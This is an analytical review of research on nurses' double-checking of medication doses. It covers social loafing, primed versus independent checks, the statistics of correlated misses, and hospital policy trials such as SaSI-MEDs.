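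For *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek ran two more experiments of this kind and split the people with partners into two groups. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures of the automated system than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. Nobody received feedback during the task, so expecting it was enough to keep people checking.

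A 25% drop in the failures each person finds is not usually enough to cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 70% of failures, each partner in a pair would find 52.5%, and together they would find 77% if their misses are unrelated. The pair loses its advantage only when a person working alone finds about 89% or more. So in Cymek's experiments, either people working alone were already close to that level, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

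Conte and Jacobs (1997) had also linked effort to accountability in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. They gave people a routine error-checking task and studied how each person's position among the checkers affected their work. A backup could make accountability clearer or obscure it, depending on the backup's status. Accountability improved accuracy and led people to spend longer on the task.

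Hospitals would struggle to give nurses the kind of feedback that Cymek promised her participants, because a nurse seldom learns that she has missed an error. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into real scans, mainly so that screeners see enough threats to stay alert, but the fakes also make it possible to count misses. A pharmacy could similarly plant errors in medication carts. On wards, the record of separate calculations that Zhao and colleagues recommend would show afterwards which nurse had the right number, and the Berlin results suggest that nurses would check more carefully if they knew their answers would be recorded.

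### When the second person can see the first one's verdict

The partners in those experiments worked at the same time, while nurses usually check one after the other. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested this order in a simulated chemical plant, where participants inspected product quality while doing two other tasks. Cymek then repeated the comparison with images made to resemble mammograms. Targets were rare, and inspection was the only task. Each of these two experiments had about 20 people inspecting alone and 40 in teams of two. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports both sets of results.

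| Experiment | What the second person saw | First person | Second person | Two people compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, blinded | Nothing from the first | No loafing | No loafing | Found more defects |
| Chemical plant, unblinded | The first person's ratings | No loafing | Verified much less | Found more defects |
| Images, blinded | Nothing from the first | No loafing | No loafing | Found more targets |
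| Images, unblinded | The first person's marks on the image | Searched longer than the second | Searched for less time than the first | Found more targets |

In the unblinded chemical-plant experiment, the second person received ratings from a highly reliable partner. She checked less and found fewer defects. She also didn't put the saved effort into her own separate task, so it is hard to see her behaviour as a sensible reallocation of time. Still, two people found more defects than one in all four experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second checker but did not eliminate it.

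With the images, second inspectors who saw the marks searched for less time but found as many targets as first inspectors, and raised fewer false alarms. The marks probably explain why the shorter search did so little harm. A mark shows where to look, so the second inspector can quickly confirm or reject it. The ratings in the chemical plant showed only that a product was faulty, and verifying that meant going through every measurement. A filled syringe is more like the rating. The dose depends on the weight, the sum and the choice of vial all being correct, and the second checker can't tell from the syringe which of them to doubt.

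How much the second person relaxes also depends on how reliable she thinks the first one is. Cymek describes an earlier experiment, apparently the one by Conte and Jacobs, in which people checked documents for errors. When a highly reliable person had checked a document first, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first person was less reliable. In another laboratory study, people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws. Some had heard that their partner was highly experienced, but that partner found only 66% of the flaws, and these participants did as well as those who had heard nothing about their partner. Seeing a colleague's mistakes seems to matter more than her reputation. On a ward, a colleague's doses are nearly always right, or nobody notices when they are wrong, so nurses mostly learn to trust each other.

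Nurses do seem to adjust their checking in this way. In Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultant who once did fieldwork on hospital wards recalls that a new nurse's work might get more attention than an experienced colleague's. He also describes what nurses called the "goldfish check", in which one nurse held up a bag of saline and a colleague confirmed it from too far away to tell anything except that it had no goldfish in it.

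In a comparison of mammogram readings that Cymek cites, radiologists who could not see a colleague's diagnosis found marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. For a dose of morphine, a false alarm usually means that two nurses repeat a calculation, which is worth doing to catch an overdose. A false alarm would matter more for a medicine that the patient needs within minutes.

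Confirmation bias can also mislead a hard-working checker who has seen the first verdict. In the interferon case, the second pharmacist had already done the sum correctly when he misread his colleague's entry, so loafing is an unlikely explanation. In the rail-control experiment by McMullan and colleagues, collaborating partners may have done worse because they searched less or because they saw what they expected, and we can't tell which from accuracy scores alone. An experiment could test this by showing second checkers the earlier verdict, promising them individual feedback, and timing their search. If they searched as long as blinded checkers and still missed more, expectation would be the likelier cause. Blinding should help with both problems, while individual feedback should mainly help with effort.

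### When the check becomes a routine

In 2005, Brian Toft and Hugh Mascie-Taylor proposed that people who repeatedly do the same verbal double-check can stop paying attention to it without noticing, and called this "involuntary automaticity". *Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) compares this to driving. A practised driver handles the car with little conscious thought, which frees her attention for other things, and she knows she is doing so. A checker under heavy workload, time pressure and stress may also be acting out of habit, but she believes she is concentrating. If the item in front of her is wrong, she sees what is normally there and is sure that it is right.

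In one example, a patient was due to have 15 radiotherapy treatments. The prescription called for a wedge, a device that weakens part of the beam, but nobody had entered it in the database that controls the machine. Before each treatment, two radiographers went through the settings aloud. The screen showed "OUT" for the wedge when it should have shown "IN", and the pair missed it on 14 of the 15 treatments. Twelve radiographers took part, in changing pairs. The patient received 2.5 times the prescribed total dose.

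If each pair had had a 50% chance of noticing the error, 14 misses in a row would have happened in about one in 16,000 such cases. With a 10% chance, it would have happened in nearly a quarter of them. Every pair's chance of noticing was therefore probably low, and replacing the people did not raise it. Such checks are usually stronger than this case suggests, because an error that the first pair catches does not become a published example. The cause is also uncertain, because nobody measured the radiographers' attention at the time. They may have been checking out of habit, as Toft and Mascie-Taylor argue, but each new pair may also have assumed that earlier pairs had treated the patient correctly, and a three-letter word on a crowded screen is easy to misread.

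*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment delivery* (Gilbert, 2015) reports doctoral research at Coventry University in which people repeatedly did a simulated radiotherapy check. They worked alone, in pairs with no set method, or in pairs using challenge and response, where one person raises each item and the other replies. Pairs using challenge and response caught errors best, but attention still lapsed as the checks went on. In a second experiment, people stayed more attentive when they regularly swapped roles and varied the order of the items.

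Challenge and response is far from an independent check, because each partner hears the other. Its advantage over unstructured pairs suggests that giving both people something to do also matters, regardless of whether they know each other's findings. Gilbert did not test an independent check, so her results don't show which method works better. Her participants also did the task for one short session, while radiographers do it for years. The remedies are cheap enough that a hospital could try them without waiting for better evidence.

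Involuntary automaticity also affects who is to blame. Toft and Gooderham argue that a clinician who misses an error should be able to say in her defence that she had warned her managers that working conditions invited such lapses, and that they did nothing. The argument depends on the lapse being unconscious. Someone who eases off because a colleague will check afterward may have chosen to, and researchers have not settled whether social loafing is usually a choice.

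### What hospital staff describe

*Double checking medicines* (2008) is the most widely cited study of how hospital staff see these problems. Gerry Armitage, a British nurse and researcher, read 991 reports of drug errors at an acute hospital in northern England and then interviewed 40 doctors, nurses and pharmacy staff. Thirty-four of them talked at length about double-checking, and most described it as inconsistent. He grouped the reasons they gave under deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

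*Do double checks improve safety?*, an episode of The Safety of Work podcast by the Australian safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae, discusses the interviews in more detail. Armitage's example of deference is a nurse who worried that a medicine was wrong and asked a more senior nurse, who told her to give it. The same thing happened to some pairs in the American simulation with insulin. Deference differs from loafing because the junior nurse made the effort to check and raised a possible error, but then gave way to her colleague. Individual feedback or a more varied routine would not have helped her, but a rule that any unresolved doubt goes to the prescriber or the pharmacy might have.

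Both people doing a check took less responsibility for it, each counting on the other to be thorough. Checks were most automatic at the bedside, where one nurse read out the label and the dose while the other nodded. Staff also decided for themselves how much attention a medicine deserved. One said they always checked blood products properly but took less trouble over something that couldn't really hurt the patient.

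These accounts don't show how large any of the effects is. Armitage chose people who had experience of medication errors, and people can't report lapses they didn't notice. The 991 reports add little. Only 12 clearly involved a failed double-check, and those who wrote the reports tended to blame the person who gave the medicine without looking into how the check had gone. Neither these reports nor the Glasgow error reports can be used to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out the doses given correctly.

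A survey from Australia supports the idea that people feel less responsible when someone else is also checking. According to The Safety of Work, when a hospital replaced double-checks with single checks for certain medicines, nurses reported feeling more responsible and accountable, and said they were more thorough when giving medicines. This is evidently the hospital that Jarman and colleagues studied in 2002. Staff there reported too few errors to show whether nurses who felt more responsible also made fewer mistakes. The nurses had also passed a competency check before the change, which may have raised their confidence by itself.

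### Why the nurses eased off when the laboratory's first checkers did not

In the trial of March 2026, early-career nurses caught about a fifth fewer errors as first checkers than they did alone, although the checks were independent. This conflicts with the Berlin experiments, where first inspectors worked as hard as people on their own, whether or not their results went to a partner. In the copper study, too, people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people who expected none. The nurses' result comes from a small subgroup, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

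Cymek measured effort, by recording how long people searched and how much of an image they covered. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* instead defines loafing as reduced individual performance in pairs, so a nurse who tries just as hard but does worse counts as loafing. The unfamiliar procedure could have made nurses do worse without trying less.

The nurses also knew more about their partners than the participants in Cymek's blinded image experiment, who did not know their partner and were told nothing about her reliability. A nurse with two years' experience has good reason to expect a partner with fifteen to catch whatever she misses. This would explain why the drop was larger among early-career nurses. Researchers could test it by assigning partners at random and comparing junior nurses paired with a senior nurse to those paired with another junior. If trust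 in the partner is the cause, only the first group should do much worse than they do alone.

A colleague's presence may itself affect how well a nurse checks. Cymek notes that company tends to improve performance on simple, well-practised tasks. For a newer nurse, calculating a child's dose may not yet be such a task, and being watched might distract her. If so, the drop should shrink when the second checker waits in another room. Part of the drop might also come from how errors were credited. A nurse told to reveal nothing could keep a doubt to herself until her colleague had finished, and the colleague might speak first. Having each nurse write down her findings before either spoke would remove that possibility.

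The most informative experiment would keep the procedure the same and change only what the first checker believes. Each nurse would practise the procedure until it was routine, then carry it out under three different instructions. She would be told that nobody will check after her, that a colleague will, or that a colleague will and each of them will get her own score. If she catches fewer errors only when she expects a colleague and no score, she is loafing, and individual feedback is the remedy. If she catches fewer errors than in her usual single check, and equally few under all three instructions, the procedure itself is getting in her way.

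## How far are two real checks from two independent ones?

In the simulation trial of March 2026, pairs of nurses missed about twice as many errors as two statistically independent checks would have. The nurses had followed the independent procedure, so priming is an unlikely cause. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

### When you can multiply two miss rates

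Suppose that each of two nurses, working alone, misses 30 out of 100 errors. If both check the same doses, the first leaves 30 errors for the second to find. The second might miss 30% of those, and 9 errors would reach patients. But if the 30 errors the first nurse missed are mostly ones that nurses find hard to catch, the second might miss 60% of them, and 18 would reach patients.

The general rule is:

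probability that both miss = first checker's miss rate × conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the probability that the second nurse misses an error that the first nurse missed. People often ignore it and estimate the chance that both nurses miss an error by multiplying their separate miss rates (for example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). This is correct only if the second nurse is just as likely to miss errors the first nurse missed as errors the first nurse caught.

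Statisticians call that independence, but hospitals define an independent double-check by its procedure. Two nurses can follow the procedure perfectly, working in separate rooms and comparing results only at the end, and can still make the same mistake if the vial has a confusing label.

### What the trial's figures imply

Westbrook and colleagues reported how many errors nurses caught alone and in pairs, but not how often the second nurse missed an error the first had missed. The last two columns below are calculated from their published averages.

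| Nurses | Missed by one nurse alone | Missed by pairs | Expected if misses were unrelated | Implied conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 0.66 |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 0.48 |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% | None possible (above 1) |

Across all nurses, a nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two independent checks would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%. Dividing that by 33.7% gives 0.66, so when the first nurse missed an error, the second also missed it about two times out of three.

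The calculation assumes that both nurses check as well as they do alone, that they belong to the same experience group, and that the pair catches an error whenever either nurse does. It also uses the raw averages, whereas the adjusted estimate, in which pairs caught 11% more errors than single nurses, implies a higher conditional miss rate of 0.78. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, where pairs caught 21% more, the rate would be 0.59. If the two nurses' misses were unrelated, pairs would have caught 34% more, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

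The experienced nurses came much closer to two independent checks. Two unrelated checks would have caught 37% more errors than one, which is within the confidence interval for the nurses' actual gain (11% to 44%), so their misses may have been unrelated, or nearly so.

Nurses missing the same errors can't fully explain the early-career result. A pair misses an error only when both nurses miss it, so even if the second nurse missed everything the first one did, the pair would miss 27.0%. The pairs missed 33.0%. The difference could be chance, since the intervals for the two figures overlap widely. Otherwise, the nurses must have checked less well in pairs than alone, or one must sometimes have talked the other out of a correct doubt.

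Early-career nurses caught about a fifth fewer errors as first checkers than when they checked alone, which puts their miss rate as first checkers at about 42%. The pair's miss rate of 33% is then possible, and the second nurse would have missed about 78% of the errors the first nurse had missed. Out of every 100 errors, she would have caught only about 9 of the 42 left to her, though nurses of her experience caught 73% of errors when they checked alone.

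The same correction applies to the trial as a whole. If first checkers of all experience levels missed about 40% of errors, as Westbrook's summary of the trial seems to imply, the conditional miss rate falls from 0.66 to 0.55. Some misses that look related are therefore probably due to reduced effort or an unfamiliar procedure. But even with a first checker who missed 40% of errors, two unrelated checks would together have missed only about 14%.

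### Easy errors and hard errors

Two people can miss the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose a ward has equal numbers of easy errors, which any nurse misses 10% of the time, and hard errors, which any nurse misses 60% of the time. Two nurses check every dose in separate rooms.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Left after the first check | 5 | 30 | 35 |
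| Left after the second check | 0.5 | 18 | 18.5 |

Each nurse alone misses 35% of the errors. If their misses were independent, 12.25% of errors (0.35 × 0.35) would get past both, but 18.5% do. The first nurse catches most of the easy errors, so of every 100 errors, 35 reach the second nurse, and 30 of those are hard. She misses 53% of the 35 because they are harder on average, and training in how to avoid priming would not change that.

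Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the general principle in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a way to make critical software more reliable, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. Engineers had often assumed that separately written versions would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware are supposed to.

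Eckhardt and Lee considered what proportion of programmers would write a version of a program that fails on each input it might receive. They showed that the versions fail independently, on average, only if this proportion is the same for every input that can occur. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another, 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying the two chances gives 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.26. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

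The chance that both nurses miss an error exceeds the product of their miss rates by the variance of the difficulty, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the ward example, both kinds of error are 25 percentage points from the mean of 35%, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Adding that to 0.1225 gives 0.185, the 18.5% in the table. A low miss rate doesn't make misses independent. If all nurses miss very few errors, but always the same ones, a second nurse adds almost nothing.

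When a system depends on several software versions, small differences in difficulty between inputs can make it fail much more often than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, every version was right on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of versions failed on each of the rest. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail more than 100,000 times less often than a single version. In their model, it failed about 100 times less often.

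### Can difficulty explain the trial?

Pairs of nurses missed 22.3% of the planted errors, while multiplying the individual miss rates predicts 11.4%. Differences in how hard the errors were to catch could explain this gap, but the variance in miss rate across errors would have to be about 0.109. For example, nurses would have to miss half of the errors less than 1% of the time and the other half about 67% of the time.

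Nurses have shown a wider spread than that. In the Toronto chemotherapy simulation, nurses using the old checklist missed 49% of the errors overall, but the rate ranged from 10% for wrong pump settings to 100% for orders that were unsuitable for the patient. Two nurses with these same miss rates for each type of error, checking separately, would both miss 39% of the errors, compared with the 24% expected from multiplying 49% by itself. The conditional miss rate would be 0.80, higher than in the 2026 trial, even without loafing or priming. These results depend on the mix of errors in the simulation, which the researchers chose.

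Planted errors don't always differ so much in difficulty. In the Lausanne opioid exercise, Hannou and colleagues found that pairs of staff noticed 55% of documented allergies, 55% of wrong drug strengths or forms, 60% of mismatched wristbands and 63% of expired drugs. If a second pair with the same rates had repeated the work separately, both pairs would have missed 17.5% of these errors. Multiplying the average miss rate by itself gives almost the same figure, 17.4%, because the four types were similarly hard to notice. Some errors within each type may still have been harder than others, so 17.5% is a lower limit for two separate checks.

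Westbrook and colleagues could use data they probably have to test whether difficulty explains the gap. For each planted error, they would square the share of nurses who missed it when checking alone, then average the squares. If the average is close to 22%, difficulty accounts for the gap, and if it is close to 11%, the gap must come from how the nurses worked in pairs. The trial had only 640 chances to detect an error, so the estimates for single errors would be rough, but 11% and 22% are far enough apart that rough estimates might be enough to tell which explanation is right.

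### An engineer's rule of thumb

Nuclear safety engineers have dealt with the same problem since at least 1983, when THERP, a handbook for predicting human error, gave formulas for how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Yang and Park (2026) give the formulas in a conference paper, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. An analyst starts with *k*, the chance that the second action fails if nothing connects it to the first, then picks one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time.

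| Level of dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first has failed | Value at *k* = 0.337 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.34 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.43 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.67 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |

The trial's 0.66 is almost exactly the handbook's value for high dependence. For experienced nurses, 0.48 is close to the value for moderate dependence, which is 0.46 at their miss rate. These matches are weak evidence. Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned the levels without a documented technical basis. It recommended revising them once there were data, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

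Yang and Park estimated the dependence between pairs of actions by student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. On a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (complete dependence), their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1. Each estimate rests on one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the actions were successive steps in operating a plant, whereas a nurse's check repeats a step that someone else has done. The method carries over to nurses' checks, though the estimates do not. Researchers can count how often the first action failed, then how many of those times the second failed too.

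A hospital or research team can do that for double-checks only if each nurse records her findings before the two compare them. The 2026 trial scored first checkers separately, so its researchers should be able to calculate the conditional miss rate without the assumptions above.

### Two people who do different things

Differences in difficulty can also help a hospital, if the errors that are hard for one check to catch are easy for the other. Suppose the first check misses 10% of one half of the errors and 60% of the other half, and the second check does the reverse. Each misses 35% overall, but together they miss only 6%, about half the 12% expected from independent checks.

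*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, concluded that using different methods to develop versions of a program lowers the probability that they fail at the same time. On a ward, the nearest equivalent would be to have a barcode scanner compare the vial with the order while a nurse recalculates the dose from the child's weight. Two nurses who read the same vial and the same chart will tend to miss the same things, even if they do it in separate rooms.

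ISMP gives an example in which repeating one check took the place of a different one. Many chemotherapy doses depend on the patient's body surface area. A hospital reviewing its procedures might find that the prescriber has calculated the area, the electronic record has recalculated it, a nurse practitioner has confirmed it and several pharmacists have checked it independently, but nobody has verified that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Another nurse recalculating the area would add very little, because few errors in it are left to find, and none of these checks would catch a drug scheduled for the wrong day.

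### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose that a hospital gives 1,000 doses, and 50 of them contain an error before anyone checks.

| Assumed or measured check | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Second check at the often-quoted rate | 95% | 2.5 |
| Two unrelated checks of the trial's quality | 88.6% | about 6 |
| Independent double-check in the trial | 77.7% | about 11 |
| Single check in the trial | 66.3% | about 17 |

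A manager who relies on the 95% figure, which comes from tests in pharmacies, expects 2.5 errors to reach patients. If her nurses do as well as the pairs in the trial, about 11 will. She will also overestimate how much the second nurse helps, because she expects a double-check to prevent about 14 more errors than a single check, which lets 17 through. In the trial's terms, it prevents about 6 more. Primed double-checks, the kind nurses mostly do on wards, may well prevent fewer.

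Westbrook writes in Hospital + Healthcare that one children's hospital gives more than 3,000 doses a day. At that volume, the difference between 2.5 and 11 errors per 1,000 doses would be more than 25 errors a day that the manager wrongly believes her staff have caught. Most would do no harm. But if she thought two nurses had already found nearly every error, she would have little reason to pay for barcode scanning, or for a form that makes someone weigh the child again.

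## Should hospitals go on requiring double-checks?

Hospitals should probably require double-checks for fewer medicines than they do now. ISMP and Westbrook, the main opponents in the dispute, agree on this. They disagree about a short list of dangerous medicines and steps, such as programming a pump for an opioid infusion. ISMP wants hospitals to keep requiring an independent double-check for these, while Westbrook wants nurses to decide when to ask for one. Nobody has compared the two policies directly. Some hospitals have dropped the second nurse without recording more errors, but they counted errors in ways that could miss an increase.

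### Where the two sides part

ISMP set out its position most fully in June 2019, before the Sydney ward study and the 2026 trial. It advises hospitals to ask which error each required check should catch, whether a second person is the best way to catch that error, and which other safeguards already cover it. It says the medicines that may qualify for a required check include opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy given into a vein, and opioids given near the spinal cord. It opposes a blanket rule for all high-alert medications or all children. It argues that a few well-placed checks would do more good than many, because staff too often lack the time to check properly.

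Three months later, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied to the review by Koyama and colleagues. It pointed out that more than half of the studies in the review covered all kinds of medicines, and only two tested double-checks for selected high-alert medications. Koyama and colleagues had also doubted that double-checks prevent much harm, because few errors harm anyone. ISMP answered that errors with the most dangerous medicines are far more likely to be catastrophic, so an average over all medicines understates the harm a well-placed check could prevent.

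ISMP is right that weak studies of broad rules can't refute a narrow one, but they can't support it either, and the little evidence on shorter lists is discouraging. A children's hospital in Michigan shortened its list before it dropped the rule. Nurses were pleased, but the error rate did not improve, according to the Children's Hospital Association. In Sydney, even the few double-checks that nurses asked for themselves were nearly all primed, so making checks rarer may not make them independent.

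*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to be stronger evidence against ISMP's position. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert medications had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked the preparation of all medications (odds ratio 6.00, 95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units with no double-check did not differ clearly from those that checked all medications (1.65, 0.52 to 5.36). If checking fewer medications caused the extra errors, units that checked none should have reported the most. Perhaps the units that count their errors most carefully are also the ones that have drawn up a list of high-alert medications to double-check.

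Westbrook, writing in Hospital + Healthcare, calls double-checking low-value care, meaning that it takes staff time without improving patients' outcomes. She argues that it also causes harm, because finding a second nurse interrupts someone else's work and can delay pain relief or antibiotics. She adds that the rule suits an older kind of hospital. More than 40% of Australian nurses now hold postgraduate qualifications, and many hospitals have barcode scanning and electronic medication systems, yet the number of medicines that require a double-check has often grown. She and her colleagues have formed a coalition of children's hospitals, policymakers, clinicians and consumers to remove the requirement.

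Her best evidence is about primed checks, the kind nurses mostly do. Her own trial found that independent double-checks helped experienced nurses, so her case against ISMP's narrower policy is mainly that busy wards can't do independent checks, as nurses in the trial told her. ISMP would reply that wards could do a few, but no hospital has published figures showing this.

### How wide the rule has become

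English hospitals require far more double-checks than ISMP recommends. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 acute hospital trusts.

| Medicines that need a double-check | Share of the 82 trusts |
|---|---|
| Controlled drugs (some or all types) | 100% |
| All medicines for children | 78% |
| Medicines that need a complex calculation | 78% |
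| Intravenous medicines | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cytotoxic drugs | 59% |
| Intravenous fluids | 38% |

Of these trusts, 63% wrote that the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. Regulators don't require most of these checks. The Royal College of Nursing says the only regulatory requirement is for medicines that involve complex calculations. Halligan and colleagues suspect that trusts added medicines to their lists one at a time, each after a local error.

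Controlled drugs, such as opioids, need to be considered separately. The law regulates them because people may misuse them, and the second nurse is there partly as a witness against theft. Studies of medication errors can't show whether a hospital still needs that witness.

### Two hospitals that relaxed the rule

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to do their double-checks. In 2019, after another error in its paediatric intensive care unit, it began to question whether the checks were worth doing. Whenever a nurse scanned a medicine that required a double-check, the electronic record locked the screen until a colleague signed. Finding a colleague took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32 minutes, and recording the dose took another 5 to 8.5 minutes.

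The unit went back to single checks for these medicines, though not for chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition or heart patients in the cardiac unit. Nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. The Children's Hospital Association reports that the error rate for the listed medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year.

Leah Konwinski and her colleagues at the hospital did not confirm that fall when they later analysed 40 months of data, covering 37,968 high-risk doses and 4,417 children. They found no significant difference between single and double checks in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) reports that a double-check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94. At about 31 doses a day, switching to single checks would save four hours of nursing time daily, close to the hospital's estimate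 of five.

Patient Safety Solutions suspects that the second nurse made no difference because staff scanned barcodes and computers were probably doing the calculations. If so, the result is a good reason to relax the rule in units with the same equipment, but little reason to relax it on wards where nurses still calculate doses from paper charts.

The other change involved chemotherapy checks, which the Michigan unit had not changed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Medication Safety*, describe a large outpatient cancer centre in Singapore where two nurses had checked each dose against a list since 2005. Auditors called the procedure a "ritualistic chant". The centre switched to independent checks, but staff ticked the boxes without looking closely at the drugs, and senior nurses made the mistakes that were found.

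In July 2011, the centre let some nurses check alone. They had to have finished six months' probation, passed the chemotherapy assessments, worked independently, and gone six months without a medical error. Everyone else kept double-checking, and the nurses who checked alone could still request a double-check. Reported errors fell significantly (p < 0.001) even though the number of patients rose. Because the centre tested single-checking by selected nurses, hospitals can't infer from its result what would happen if new nurses checked chemotherapy alone.

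### What those error counts can miss

Both hospitals compared the periods before and after they changed the rule, without a similar unit that kept the old rule throughout, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. In Michigan, the first year of single checks must have overlapped with the covid-19 pandemic, which changed how hospitals worked and whom they admitted. In Singapore, errors had fluctuated for years before the change, and a test that compares two proportions can't separate a policy's effect from such fluctuations.

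Hospitals also tend to review a rule after things have gone badly. Error counts that are unusually high by chance usually fall again whatever the hospital does, so a change made at the peak looks successful. This effect, called regression to the mean, may explain some of the early improvement in Michigan, where an error had prompted the review.

Small numbers are a further problem. Konwinski and her colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08% for reported errors. It can't describe the difference between the two policies, because it excludes zero and the difference was not significant (p = 0.49). It is more likely to be the error rate itself, which would mean only 8 to 30 reports in the whole study. If there were 20, and each policy covered half the doses, a split of 13 to 7 could easily be chance. One policy could nearly double the other's error rate, and the study would not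 detect it. (The rates of 1.21% and 0.78% must have a different denominator, since 1% of the doses would be about 380 errors.)

The comparison of deaths is even less sensitive, because most children who die in intensive care die of their illness. If 2% of the 4,417 children died, that would be about 88 deaths, and the comparison could not detect one more caused by a wrong dose. Preventing such a death is the main reason ISMP gives for keeping the check.

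An earlier Australian change, apparently the one Jarman and colleagues studied, had the same weakness. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a hospital in Victoria stopped having a second nurse check chemotherapy, epidural drugs, variable doses of insulin and high-dose potassium, among others. ISMP would keep double-checks for a similar list, but staff reported too few errors to support a conclusion.

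Incident reports can fall when a hospital drops double-checks, even if more errors reach patients. Staff can report only the errors that someone notices, and the second nurse is often the person who would notice. Suppose that nurses make 100 errors a month under either rule. With double-checks, a colleague catches 30 errors, and staff report three of those and two of the 70 that reach patients, for a total of five reports. With single checks, all 100 errors reach patients, and staff report about three. Reports fall by 40%, while errors that reach patients rise by 43%.

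How much this matters depends on whether a hospital counts errors that someone caught in time. Chua and colleagues surveyed 24 Singapore nurses who checked alone. Nine agreed that an error would more easily go unnoticed, and nine disagreed. Twelve said that checking alone had added to their stress, although most preferred it.

### How many nursing hours are at stake

Westbrook now estimates that double-checking takes about 300 nurse-hours a day in one children's hospital, citing the Sydney study that she and her colleagues published in 2020. The estimate in that paper was 133. She doesn't explain the difference, but most of it comes from different assumptions.

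The older figure came from 1,800 doses a day and 6.4 minutes a check. Westbrook now starts from more than 3,000 doses a day and six to nine minutes a check. If 69% of 3,000 doses needed a double-check and each check still took 6.4 minutes, the total would be 221 hours a day. Reaching 300 would require a six-minute check of every dose, or a check of nearly nine minutes for each of the 69% that need one.

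The dollar cost seems to come from a different calculation. It rose from 2.7 million to 4.5 million Australian dollars a year, which is exactly the ratio of 3,000 doses to 1,800, so it fits 221 hours a day better than 300. At the hourly cost implied by the older paper, 300 hours a day would come to about 6 million dollars a year. Rather than quote one of these totals, a hospital would do better to count its own doses, find the share that needs a second nurse, and time a sample of checks.

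National estimates are rougher still. Westbrook gives about 5 million Australian dollars a day for all Australian hospitals. The British trial registry ISRCTN (2026) gives £412 million to £1.28 billion a year for the National Health Service, and cites the same 6.4 minutes from Sydney. Dropping the check would give nurses more time for other care, but hospitals would not save this money because they would still pay the nurses. No study has yet measured what patients get from that extra time.

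### The British programme

The largest attempt to settle the question is SaSI-MEDs, a five-year British programme that began in January 2025. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues describe five parts, including interviews about why double-checking persists, observation of current practice, a feasibility study and a randomised trial. According to the Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs* summary, the observation study has approval to record which errors a second nurse catches and which both nurses miss.

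No results on single-checking exist yet. The feasibility study will make single-checking the default in six hospital services. ISRCTN listed it in August 2026 as not yet recruiting, but NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study* page now lists it as under way. Researchers will observe at most 1,080 doses and do not plan to test statistically whether errors rise. The study excludes cancer services, just as chemotherapy was excluded in Michigan.

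The trial that follows will randomise whole groups of staff and patients, with some on a waiting list. Those groups will keep double-checking while they wait, giving the researchers the comparison that Michigan and Singapore lacked. The researchers will identify errors by watching nurses and reading patients' records, so the result won't depend on what staff choose to report. One weakness in the plan for the feasibility study is that the research nurse who watches the dose also judges whether it contained an error, whereas the reviewer in Sydney did not know how the nurses had checked.

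The trial will test whether single-checking is "non-inferior", meaning that it raises the error rate by no more than an agreed margin. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, plan to set that margin using two workshops, one with five or six health professionals and one with five or six patients and members of the public. They will also consider error rates from the observations and what is practical for a trial.

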